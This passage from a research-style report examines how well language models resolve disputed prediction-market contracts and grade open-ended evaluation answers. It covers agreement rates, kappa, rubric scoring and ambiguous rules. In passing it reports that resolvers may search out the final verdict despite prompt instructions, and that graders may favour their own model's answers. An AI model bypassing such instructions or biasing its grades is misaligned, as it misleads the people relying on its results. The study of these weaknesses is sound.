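| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 166 (64.1%) |
| GPT-4o-search-preview | 185 (71.4%) | 223 (86.1%) |

Only four of the 259 contracts separate the top three models. The 95% interval around DeepSeek's result runs from about 85% to 93%, so their order could easily be luck. The gap between them and the two OpenAI models, which were older, is too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

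The last column shows how stable each model's answers were across runs, which is separate from whether they were right. GPT-4o-search-preview gave the same answer across runs far more often than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 contracts and changed its answer between runs on only 10, so on at least 18 contracts it gave the same dissenting answer in all three runs. Rerunning a model removes some random errors, but it does not help if the model finds the same misleading article or reads the rule the same way each time.

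### Whether the models could look up the outcome

The models worked on contracts that had already closed. An instruction in the prompt was meant to keep them from reading UMA's verdict, but there was no date filter like Kota's. Even a model that obeys the prompt may read the outcome, because it has to open a page to learn when it was written. It could also remember an older dispute from its training data.

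A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let A be the measured agreement rate and L the share of contracts on which the model found the outcome and copied it. Its agreement rate on the other contracts is then

(A − L) / (1 − L)

With A = 0.896, a model that copied the outcome on 30% of the contracts would have agreed with UMA on 85% of the rest, and one that copied on half would have agreed on 79%. Nobody has measured L, but it cannot have been close to 1, because even the best model disagreed with UMA on 27 contracts. GPT-4o-search-preview, a model specialised for search, did poorly, which is weak evidence that the outcomes were not so easy to find. But that model may have been worse at using what it found.

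The instruction alone therefore does not prove that the final outcome stayed out of the search results. A live test like UMA's would avoid the problem, as would checking the models' search logs for pages that mention the verdict. The problem matters for the claim that a model could replace the voters, because a model that answers before the vote has no verdict to copy.

### How difficult the disputes were

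A disputed question can soon become easy to resolve. Suppose a contract asks whether a football team will win. Someone proposes Yes with two minutes left, and someone else disputes this because the game isn't over. The team then wins, another person proposes Yes, and nobody objects. The contract is still recorded as disputed, but a model resolving it a month later only needs the final score.

Polymarket's procedure allows this because only a second dispute leads to a vote. UMA explains that after a first dispute, the settlement ignores the first request. Polymarket Guide's *The Resolution Process* describes the case in which the first proposal comes too early and the second on time. Wen and colleagues present a typical history with one dispute, followed by a second proposal and a resolution. In such cases the reference verdict is probably an unchallenged proposal rather than the result of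 a vote by token holders.

UMA wrote in June 2025 that premature proposals caused more than 80% of disputes. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 53.9% ended in "too early", 24.8% in Yes, 19.3% in No and 2.0% in "unknown". The two shares differ, possibly because they cover different periods, but timing is the main cause of disputes in both. This is consistent with sports being the largest category among Wen and colleagues' 558 disputed events, at 31.5%, since most games have a clear result once they are over.

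Suppose a model matches the outcome in 98% of the contracts where the only problem was timing. If those made up half of the 259 contracts, the overall rate of 89.6% would imply 81% agreement on the rest. If they made up 80%, agreement on the rest would be only 56%, not much better than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues do not separate the two groups, so their results could come from a model that handles real disagreements fairly well or from one that handles them badly. Reporting the twice-disputed contracts separately would largely settle this, because voters decided those contracts.

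The test also leaves out "too early", the verdict that UMA's voters reach most often. When a market's second or later request ends in that verdict, UMA's rules keep the market open and create another request. A market with a final outcome has therefore moved past "too early", so the models never had to recognise that an event was still undecided, which a live resolver has to do all the time.

### When the reference verdict may be wrong

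Even a clean test on twice-disputed contracts would measure agreement with the voters rather than accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that when a vote is final, the winning side defines the correct outcome, and the system has no independent check on it. Their example is a March 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, which drew about $7 million in trading. Someone proposed Yes although the countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the contract still resolved Yes. A model that read the news correctly and rejected Yes would be marked wrong in any test that treats this outcome as correct.

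The dispute over Zelensky's suit was between people who accepted the same facts, unlike the mineral case, where the public evidence pointed to a clear answer and the vote went against it. Liu and colleagues exclude contracts like the suit one from their analysis because a vote cannot be objectively wrong if the rule supports more than one reading. For these contracts, an agreement rate measures how well a model predicts the voters' reading, which may be useful to a trader but is little help to anyone who hopes a model would be fairer than the voters.

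UMA defends its system by saying that 99.6% of disputed assertions end in a strong consensus. But it penalizes voters on the losing side, which encourages consensus whether or not the majority is right. Many disputes are also about timing, where consensus is easy to reach.

The effect of wrong reference verdicts can be worked out for Yes-or-No questions. If the model is wrong in a share m of cases, the reference is wrong in a share r, and the errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

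Agreement = (1 − m)(1 − r) + mr

If a model and human voters are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of the questions. They would agree on 90% if one were always right and the other were wrong 10% of the time, whether the model or the voters made the errors. The agreement rate alone does not show which of these cases holds.

It is also optimistic to assume that models and voters make mistakes independently, because they read many of the same news reports and a false report can mislead both. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the voters can score higher than a more accurate one. To find out who is right, someone who has seen neither verdict would have to check the evidence on the disputed cases and on a sample of the agreed ones, where any shared mistakes would be.

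### Agreement beyond chance

A program that always answered No would match about 71% of the verdicts in Bosse and colleagues' set without doing any research. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected if each side gave its verdicts at random but kept its own share of Yes and No. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the program that always answers No gets 0.

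Take a set with 30% Yes outcomes, close to that of Bosse and colleagues, and assume that the model answers Yes equally often. By chance, both would answer Yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions and No on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so pₑ is 0.58. An agreement rate of 95% then gives

κ = (0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.88

The assumption of equal shares matters little here. If the model answered Yes only 25% of the time and all its errors were missed Yes outcomes, kappa would still be about 0.88.

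Now take a set with 41% Yes outcomes and an agreement rate of 82.4%. Chance agreement is 0.41² + 0.59² = 0.516, and

κ = (0.824 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.64

The first resolver achieves 88% of the possible improvement over chance agreement, and the second achieves 64%. These figures are more informative than the raw agreement rates of 95% and 82.4%, because guessing would produce less agreement on the second set.

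Wen and colleagues do not report how many of their 259 contracts ended in Yes, so readers cannot calculate kappa exactly. Liu and colleagues counted UMA votes, and 56% of those that ended in Yes or No ended in Yes. If the 259 contracts split the same way, chance agreement would be about 51%, and kappa would be roughly 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-search-preview.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. If the model and the reference verdicts each resolve 5% of questions Yes, 95% agreement gives a kappa of just 0.47. The low value is appropriate, because such a resolver would miss half of the events that happened, but kappas from sets with very different shares of Yes are hard to compare. Kappa also cannot correct for errors in the reference verdicts, because it is calculated from the same verdicts as the agreement rate.

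### Newer models and live benchmarks

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Even Kota's study of May 2026 used GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which were small or already old by then. The best evidence for newer models is Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, where agreement was above 90%. Today's strongest models would probably do better, especially on questions where older agents could not operate a database. Their accuracy will also be harder to measure, because as it approaches the accuracy of the reference verdicts, more of the remaining disagreements will be mistakes in the reference verdicts.

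Live forecasting contests have automated resolution more cautiously than research projects have. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments for forecasting bots with about 60 questions each, and describes question writing and resolution as fully automated. When it introduced the series, Metaculus listed public data sources such as share prices, Google Trends and FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A short program can resolve such questions by fetching a number and comparing it with a threshold, so full automation does not require a language model's judgment. Metaculus also planned to add questions written by language models, and it expects MiniBench's results to be slightly noisier than those of its main tournament.

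That main tournament has 300 to 500 questions a season and a $50,000 prize pool, and Metaculus has its own experienced writers write and curate the questions. According to Bosse and colleagues, other benchmarks, such as ForecastBench, also depend on either human curation or recurring data like economic indicators and sports statistics. Bosse and colleagues instead let models resolve all 1,499 of their questions, including ones on court cases and diplomacy.

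## Grading open-ended answers in AI evaluations

Researchers have tested forecasting resolvers on a few hundred or a few thousand questions at a time. They have tested graders, the models that mark answers in AI evaluations, on much larger samples, often with several experts marking the same answer. The experts don't always agree, and their agreement rate gives a rough ceiling for how often the grader can agree with them. Evaluations mainly use graders to match an answer to a reference answer, score it against a rubric, or compare it with another answer.

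### Matching an answer to a reference

In an open-ended evaluation, the developer writes a question and a correct answer, called the reference. The tested model receives only the question. The grader then receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, converted multiple-choice tests to open-ended questions graded against a reference answer. They instruct the grader to judge only whether an answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct. An answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. A numerical answer must be within 1% of the reference.

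A grader must use judgment to decide whether an answer means the same thing as the reference answer. For example, one biology question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the reference answer begins with "nuclear membrane". If a model answers "nucleus" and gets the rest of the list right, a lenient grader would accept the answer because a cell without a nucleus has no nuclear membrane either, but a strict grader would reject it because a nucleus and its membrane are different things.

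A reference answer makes the grader's job much easier. One question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is right for the gas alone. A grader with the reference only has to see that 2.89 is not zero, while a grader without it has to notice the word "total", which Gemma 3 apparently overlooked.

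Chandak and colleagues measured this difference on competition mathematics, where software can check the answers. They reported agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but estimates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' shares of "correct" verdicts. A small Qwen3 model given the reference answers reached 0.97. DeepSeek V3, about 400 times larger, reached 0.98 with the reference answers but only 0.72 without them.

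For questions answered in words, two of the researchers independently marked about 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the larger graders given a reference answer agreed with a human about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were wrong answers marked as correct.

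The selection probably helped the graders, as screening did with Bosse and colleagues' forecasting questions. It removed many questions on law, psychology and history, where several answers can be right and an incomplete reference can mislead graders. In a check of 624 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders using references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers.

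### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric suits longer answers that have no single correct form. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, tests models on medical conversations using criteria written by physicians. The grader receives the conversation, the model's answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes undesirable content. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. An answer that earns 14 points out of 20 but meets a criterion worth −4 scores 10/20, or 0.5.

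Physicians use judgment when they choose the criteria and weights, and the grader uses it when applying them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. In one, a user has acute chest pain, and a criterion gives nine points for advice to call 119, Japan's emergency number. Of 54 answers from 18 models, 48 met it. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't give the number. A Japanese patient would probably know what to dial, so a doctor might pass these answers, but the criterion's wording supports failing them.

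Under HealthBench's grading prompt, an answer need not include every example that a criterion introduces with "such as". But following the wording faithfully does not help if the criterion is wrong. The chest-pain case came from Brazil. After direct translation, the criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met it.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) used much longer rubrics to test whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The rubrics divide the work into ever smaller requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers, and the grader passes or fails each one. The overall score is a weighted average of these grades. The small requirements leave less to the grader's discretion, but writing each rubric took several weeks.

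### Comparing two answers

A grader can also decide which of two answers is better without scoring either. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used this method to grade work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slides. Experts read a request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and professionals. An experimental grader based on GPT-5 did the same task.

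Graders need judgment mainly when they weigh one quality against another. Suppose a manager asks for a presentation on next year's budget. One version has the right figures, but text runs off the slides, and the other looks professional but gets one total wrong. An expert with time to fix the layout may prefer the first, and one who cares most about a finished appearance may prefer the second. Experts in the study weighed both kinds of fault. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly for failing to follow instructions.

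The comparison gives 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's verdict and A the grader's, their agreement is the average of

1 − |H − A|

The grader scored 65.7% on this measure, and pairs of experts scored 70.8%. These percentages look better than they are, because calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader closed at most about three-quarters of the gap between that baseline and the experts' score.

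### How closely graders agree with experts

Many rubric evaluations use the F1 score, which counts mistakes in both directions. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the expert mark as met, FP the number that only the grader marks as met, and FN the number that only the expert does. Balanced or macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". In HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their judgments, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

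Several newer checks use 2026 models or benchmarks. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) covers answers to questions about past chats, and *MKA* (2026) covers pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks. The physicians' judgments for HealthBench come from Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

| Check | Sample | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
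|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | 96 to 98 answers, two human graders | Agreement rate | 92.9% and 90.6% | 92.7% |
| *MKA* | Pass-or-fail criteria, three human raters | Agreement rate | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians | Agreement rate | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |
| Hisada and colleagues | 997 criteria, two physicians per case | Balanced F1 | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |
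| Starace and colleagues | Attempts to replicate five papers | F1 | 0.83 | None reported |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 tasks | 1 − \|H − A\| | 65.7% | 70.8% |

HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. Hisada and colleagues tested more recent models and found scores of 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.850 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Much of the improvement may come from the reference verdicts, because the team settled disagreements between physicians before comparing their verdicts with the graders'.

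That step also explains how all nine graders in the Japanese study could appear to beat the physicians. The figure of 0.756 comes from comparing one physician with another, while the graders' figures come from comparing them with the settled verdicts. Against those verdicts, the two groups of physicians' marks scored 0.858 and 0.898, both above the best grader. This comparison favors the physicians, since their own marks helped form the verdicts. Even so, a grader can exceed two physicians' agreement with each other while being less accurate than either. If each physician is right 87% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on only 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, which is below the score of a grader that is right 85% of the time. A fairer test would compare the grader with another physician who had no part in setting the verdicts.

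When people almost always agree with each other, reporting a grader's agreement as a percentage of theirs can hide a large difference in disagreement rates. *MKA* describes its grader as reaching 96.4% of the human level, but the grader disagreed with people on 3.8% of comparisons, 19 times the 0.2% rate at which people disagreed with each other.

Results also vary by task within a single field. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores and tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as graders on five clinical tasks. The best of these models matched or exceeded agreement between physicians on three tasks, but fell short on difficult published diagnoses (87% against 92%) and patient management decisions (84% against 95%). On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians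 on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 each agreed on at most 30%.

Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the published diagnoses and from 46% to 61% on the cases with the 19-point rubric. Since so few cases could not have taught it much medicine, it probably learned how strictly these physicians applied the rubric, which the written rules did not convey. Putting five scored examples in the prompt did not consistently help.

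### Why agreement falls when criteria call for judgment

To grade a short factual answer, a grader usually only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. A rubric item can also require the grader to decide how much detail is enough or how serious an omission is. In *LexRubric* (2026), a grader marking answers to 50 legal tasks agreed with three experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. Writing the rubric also takes judgment. When people wrote their own rubrics for the business cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed by 3.6 items on average.

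Some items are harder to check than others, even when the criteria are perfectly clear. On Starace and colleagues' replication attempts, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.94 when judging whether a result matched the paper, 0.82 when judging whether an experiment had run, and 0.72 when judging whether the code was a correct implementation. To judge the code, it had to work out what a program would do by reading it, and even an expert often cannot tell without running the program.

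*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people mark the same answers to questions about culture under different rubrics, which separates the effect of the criterion from the difficulty of the answers. The correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. Human disagreement can't fully explain the drop, because these figures are relative to how well people agree with each other. The models seem to apply a standard of their own on subjective matters, so agreement among them is weak evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human marks increased only the models' agreement with each other.

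Differences in strictness are not the main reason experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, but which physician did the marking accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the study judged an answer's quality from the same marks.

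Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation multiplied the odds of physician disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they disagree more about how it should handle a patient's leaving out something important. Supplying the missing information might therefore increase agreement a little, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

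Sometimes the rubric does not cover the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Five answers reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive statute, a case the marking rules did not address. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the models marked them as the third examiner did, so choosing the model that agrees best with the panel would hide the fact that a qualified examiner reads the rules differently.

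### How a high average can hide a bias

Suppose a grader marks 500 answers from each of two models and is right on 95% of the 1,000. Model A truly answers 70% correctly and model B 65%. If the 50 errors are spread evenly over both models and both directions, they cancel out and A keeps its lead. But if all 50 are correct answers by A that the grader marks wrong, A's score drops to 60% and B appears to be better, even though the grader is still right on 95% of the answers.

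Real graders show milder versions of this. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used graders to choose between pairs of rules. With all the answers pooled, each grader made the same choice as people, but the result sometimes reversed for particular models and datasets. DeepSeek's systematic errors worked against the human preference in 29 of 48 comparisons when it marked on a five-point scale, and in 4 when it only chose a type of error and a fixed table supplied the score.

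Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, and they connect this to models' tendency to favor their own answers. Lower agreement alone does not establish this bias, because experts also agree less with each other about capable models' work, which is harder to distinguish from a professional's. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four tasks where they looked for it.

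Claude graded the published diagnoses more strictly than physicians did, giving them an average of 71% against the physicians' 88%, but it was more generous than physicians on emergency cases. Constant leniency distorts a ranking less than leniency that varies between models. The business grader in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* scored answers 6.4 points higher than people did on average, and if every model gained the same amount, their order would not change. The scores would still be too high for judging whether a model has reached a fixed standard. Developers can detect both constant and varying leniency by reporting wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each tested model.

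### What carries over to forecasting questions

A grader with a complete reference only compares an answer with a known fact, whereas a forecasting resolver usually has to find that fact before making the comparison. Agreement rates for graders therefore do not predict how accurate a resolver will be, but they do suggest that a resolver with the right official figure should rarely make an error when comparing it with a clear threshold. Consistent with this, UMA's bot was almost always right on results it could look up directly.

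A grader sometimes faces much the same search problem as a resolver. PaperBench's grader cannot always read an agent's whole submission, so it ranks the files by relevance and may leave out the one that matters. A grader also needs outside facts when its reference is incomplete. For 26 correct answers that their references did not cover, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from graders with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 from graders that also had retrieved facts.

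Graders and resolvers typically err in different directions. Graders without references tend to pass plausible wrong answers, while Kota's resolvers tended to answer No when their search found nothing. A grader starts with a finished answer that may look convincing, while a resolver often starts with a question and no reports.

Vague criteria should affect resolvers as they affect graders, because the effect arises when either compares a case with the criteria. A grader deciding whether an answer is "clear enough" and a resolver deciding whether a jacket is a suit both rely on a standard that the text does not fully define. Resolvers therefore need to be measured against human agreement, as graders do, but the main tests of resolvers did not measure it.

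In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), graders rarely abstained. Similarly, Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents would have annulled none of their forecasting questions.

Language models that resolve questions may also trust their memory over the supplied evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that graders tended to ignore a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. When the new reference agreed with what they had learned, they graded against it almost as accurately as against the original. Resolvers could face conflicts between evidence and training more often, because the events they check usually happened after their training data ended.

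A grader marks each model's answer separately, so it can penalize one model's style. A resolver gives one verdict per question, which applies to every forecaster, so bias against a particular model carries over to resolution only indirectly. For example, a resolver that answers No too often favors forecasters who give low probabilities, even if it never sees a forecast.

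## Questions whose wording or evidence supports more than one verdict

Some questions stay open even when the resolver has every fact, because the rules fit two verdicts about equally well. Other questions can be very hard to resolve but still have only one right verdict, such as whether the US Treasury's sanctions list gained five names linked to Venezuela by the deadline. Anyone who queries the list correctly will get the same answer.

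*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to establish what its writer meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), by the newsletter Free Systems, retells a case of ambiguity from 1863, when a Liverpool merchant sold cotton due to arrive from Bombay on the ship Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed that season, and the seller meant the one leaving in December while the buyers meant the October one. The court held that the two sides had never agreed, which in effect annulled the contract. A sailing date would have prevented that dispute, whereas the word "suit" in the Zelensky contract was vague and only a definition could have fixed it.

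### Three contested markets

After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on the result. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes the resolver's choice between "official information," which pointed to Maduro, and a "consensus of credible reporting," which pointed to the opposition. If the rules accept both kinds of source without ranking them, a resolver can defend either verdict. More evidence of fraud would not help, because the dispute is over which source takes priority. A sentence in the rules ranking the sources would have settled that before trading began.

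Hall's second example is a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, as determined by the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office did not update the site until November 13. In Hall's view, traders who picked November 12 were right about the shutdown and lost because of a website administrator's delay. Their complaint about the rule is reasonable, but the rule supports only one verdict, and a model that answered "November 12" would have misapplied it.

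In the third case, two exchanges with different rules settled the same question differently. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's halftime show. She danced and mouthed the lyrics, but she had no microphone and nobody heard her sing. Traders had bet on who would perform, with $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket resolved her contract Yes because it counted her live presence as a performance. Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung, so it used a clause that lets it settle at its discretion when the rules do not address an ambiguity. It paid out at the last traded price, $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No.

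The platforms defined "perform" differently, so the two outcomes conflict less than they seem to. Anyone testing a model on such questions therefore has to give it the platform's full rules along with the title. Even then, no Yes-or-No answer could match Kalshi's outcome. The payout also differed from annulling the market and refunding traders, since someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents made 16 cents per contract and someone who had bought it at 60 cents lost 34. One Yes trader filed a complaint with the federal derivatives regulator, seeking about $3,700.

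### Models rarely annul

The best available evidence suggests that models seldom annul questions, even those with no fair verdict. The system in Bosse and colleagues' study annulled only five of 1,499 questions, the five that its Claude Opus 4.5 tiebreaker rejected. An expert who checked 100 of the questions annulled three, only one of which the system had also annulled.

Bosse and colleagues estimate the share of questions that needed annulment in the same way as the resolver's error rate:

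(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

The 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%. Across the full set, that corresponds to between 16 and 126 questions, with an estimate of about 59. Even 16 is three times the number of questions that the system annulled.

The expert annulled three questions, all because data was missing. The government shutdown caused one of these annulments. For the other two questions, the allowed sources did not publish the required data. A person who checks the named source will notice this, but an agent that relies on search snippets may find a number elsewhere and never learn that the allowed sources can't resolve the question.

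The order in which the models worked also limited annulments. Opus received only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. When a source publishes nothing, the three Gemini agents can easily agree on No, so the question never reaches Opus, the only model that would annul questions. Sending Opus a random sample of the 1,368 unanimous questions would have given a rough estimate of how many annulments the system missed this way.

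When a question that should have been annulled resolves No, whoever gave the lowest probability gains an undeserved advantage. But a resolver that annuls whenever evidence is thin also distorts the scoring, because it removes obscure events and leaves well-reported ones, which are often easier to forecast. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, roughly twice the rate Bosse and colleagues estimate for their own questions. A low rate is therefore plausible for questions that have passed strict screening, but five annulments in 1,499 questions is still too low.

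### What a forced choice hides

Most tests of graders and resolvers ask people for a single verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the results. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. A forced-choice test still makes the rater pick one.

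Suppose 70% of the people who judge a contract answer Yes and 30% answer No. This could mean that 70% consider Yes the only acceptable verdict and 30% consider No the only one. It could also mean that everyone accepts both verdicts and 70% happen to lean towards Yes. The people disagree sharply in one case and not at all in the other, but the recorded answers are identical. If a is the share of raters who accept only Yes, c the share who accept both, and f the probability that someone who accepts both picks Yes when forced, then

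Share answering Yes = a + f × c

The recorded share alone is not enough to distinguish a from c. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the full model also accounts for mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a reading they would have accepted on reflection.

People and models may also have different values of f. Kota's models tended to answer No when in doubt, and other resolvers may lean toward Yes. These differences can make the worse model look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions have one right verdict, the other 40 allow either, and the people who supply the reference verdicts always choose No on those 40.

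| | 60 clear questions | 40 questions that allow both | Agreement with forced verdicts | Acceptable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 right | Yes on all 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 40 right | No on all 40 | 80% | 80% |

Model A never gives a bad verdict, yet the usual test prefers model B, which gets a third of the clear questions wrong.

The numbers in the table are invented, but Guerdan and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, a grader chosen by its agreement with forced ratings performed 31% worse than the one chosen with their own method. They measured performance by how well a grader did its eventual job, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic.

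One remedy is to have each rater give a "response set" of every rating they consider reasonable. For a Yes-or-No question, the possible sets are Yes alone, No alone, and both. Adding a "Maybe" option works equally well if raters must choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. For forecasting questions, "Maybe" should not also cover missing evidence, because a resolver may be able to wait for late figures, but waiting will not clarify an ambiguous word such as "perform".

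Response sets can inflate every model's score if raters accept both verdicts too easily, because no verdict on those questions counts as wrong. People with money on an outcome also have a reason to claim that a rule was unclear when it goes against them, so the method suits paid raters with no stake better than traders or token holders. Existing data such as UMA's recorded outcomes can't be used as response sets, because each outcome is a forced verdict. Wen and colleagues found 89.6% agreement between DeepSeek V3.1 and UMA's outcomes, but both sides may have been reasonable in some of the disagreements, and only new ratings could show how many.

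### Rewording contested legal questions

Judges face the same problem with statutes and contracts, and legal scholars have tested whether models read disputed wording consistently. Their interest grew after Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, considered whether installing a trampoline at ground level was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. One dictionary definition required something natural, and another required an aesthetic purpose. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning. Its definition was broader, also covering practical changes to land, and fitted his intuition better.

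Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023) argues that a model can give courts a better sense of how likely each meaning of a contract is, if the parties used their words in the common public sense. One of their examples suggests a limit, because their models read a loan agreement as clearly ruling out early repayment, whereas the court had found its wording ambiguous.

Jonathan Choi reworded each of five scenarios from that work about 2,000 times. Scher (2026) reports in *Beyond Words* that OpenAI's GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in one answer and, after a slight rewording, equally confident in the opposite answer. Choi also put identical questions to eight models and 1,007 people. The models' agreement score was 0.051, close to zero, and the people's was 0.285. The human score is also low, as one would expect for contested questions, but people did share some intuitions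 about the words, unlike the models, which shared almost none.

Choi measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities instead of the text it printed. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, is zero, the model always prints its most probable answer, so repeated runs can look unanimous even if another answer was almost as probable. Choi asked the model for a number from 0 (no) to 100 (yes) and averaged the likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives 60% probability to "100" and 40% to "0" scores 60, although it would print "100" at temperature zero.

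Scher applied this method, with 100 rewordings of each question, to eight decisions by the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court. In four of the eight, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the court's majority on whether the text was ambiguous. With so few cases, the total matters less than the individual results.

In a case about whether Amazon had to pay workers in Oregon for time spent in security queues, the court found the statute's wording ambiguous, and the model's average score of 66 seemed to reflect that ambiguity. However, its individual scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so much of the apparent doubt came from averaging confident answers that contradicted each other. In a case about unpaid estate tax, Scher counted a match because both the court's majority and the model treated the text as clear. But the majority held that a time limit applied to only one of two verbs, while the model was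 almost certain that it applied to both. In a dispute over the powers of an acting official, the model's score never fell below 99.79, although the judges had split over the meaning.

Some of the mismatches may be due to Scher's prompts. In the sample prompt about an extradition treaty, Scher asked what "charged with" means without including the treaty's other provisions, which the court had relied on. A resolver given the full rules would have more context.

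*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 138 insurance scenarios, 15 models and nine ways of asking each question. Some of the changes in wording were minor, such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings.

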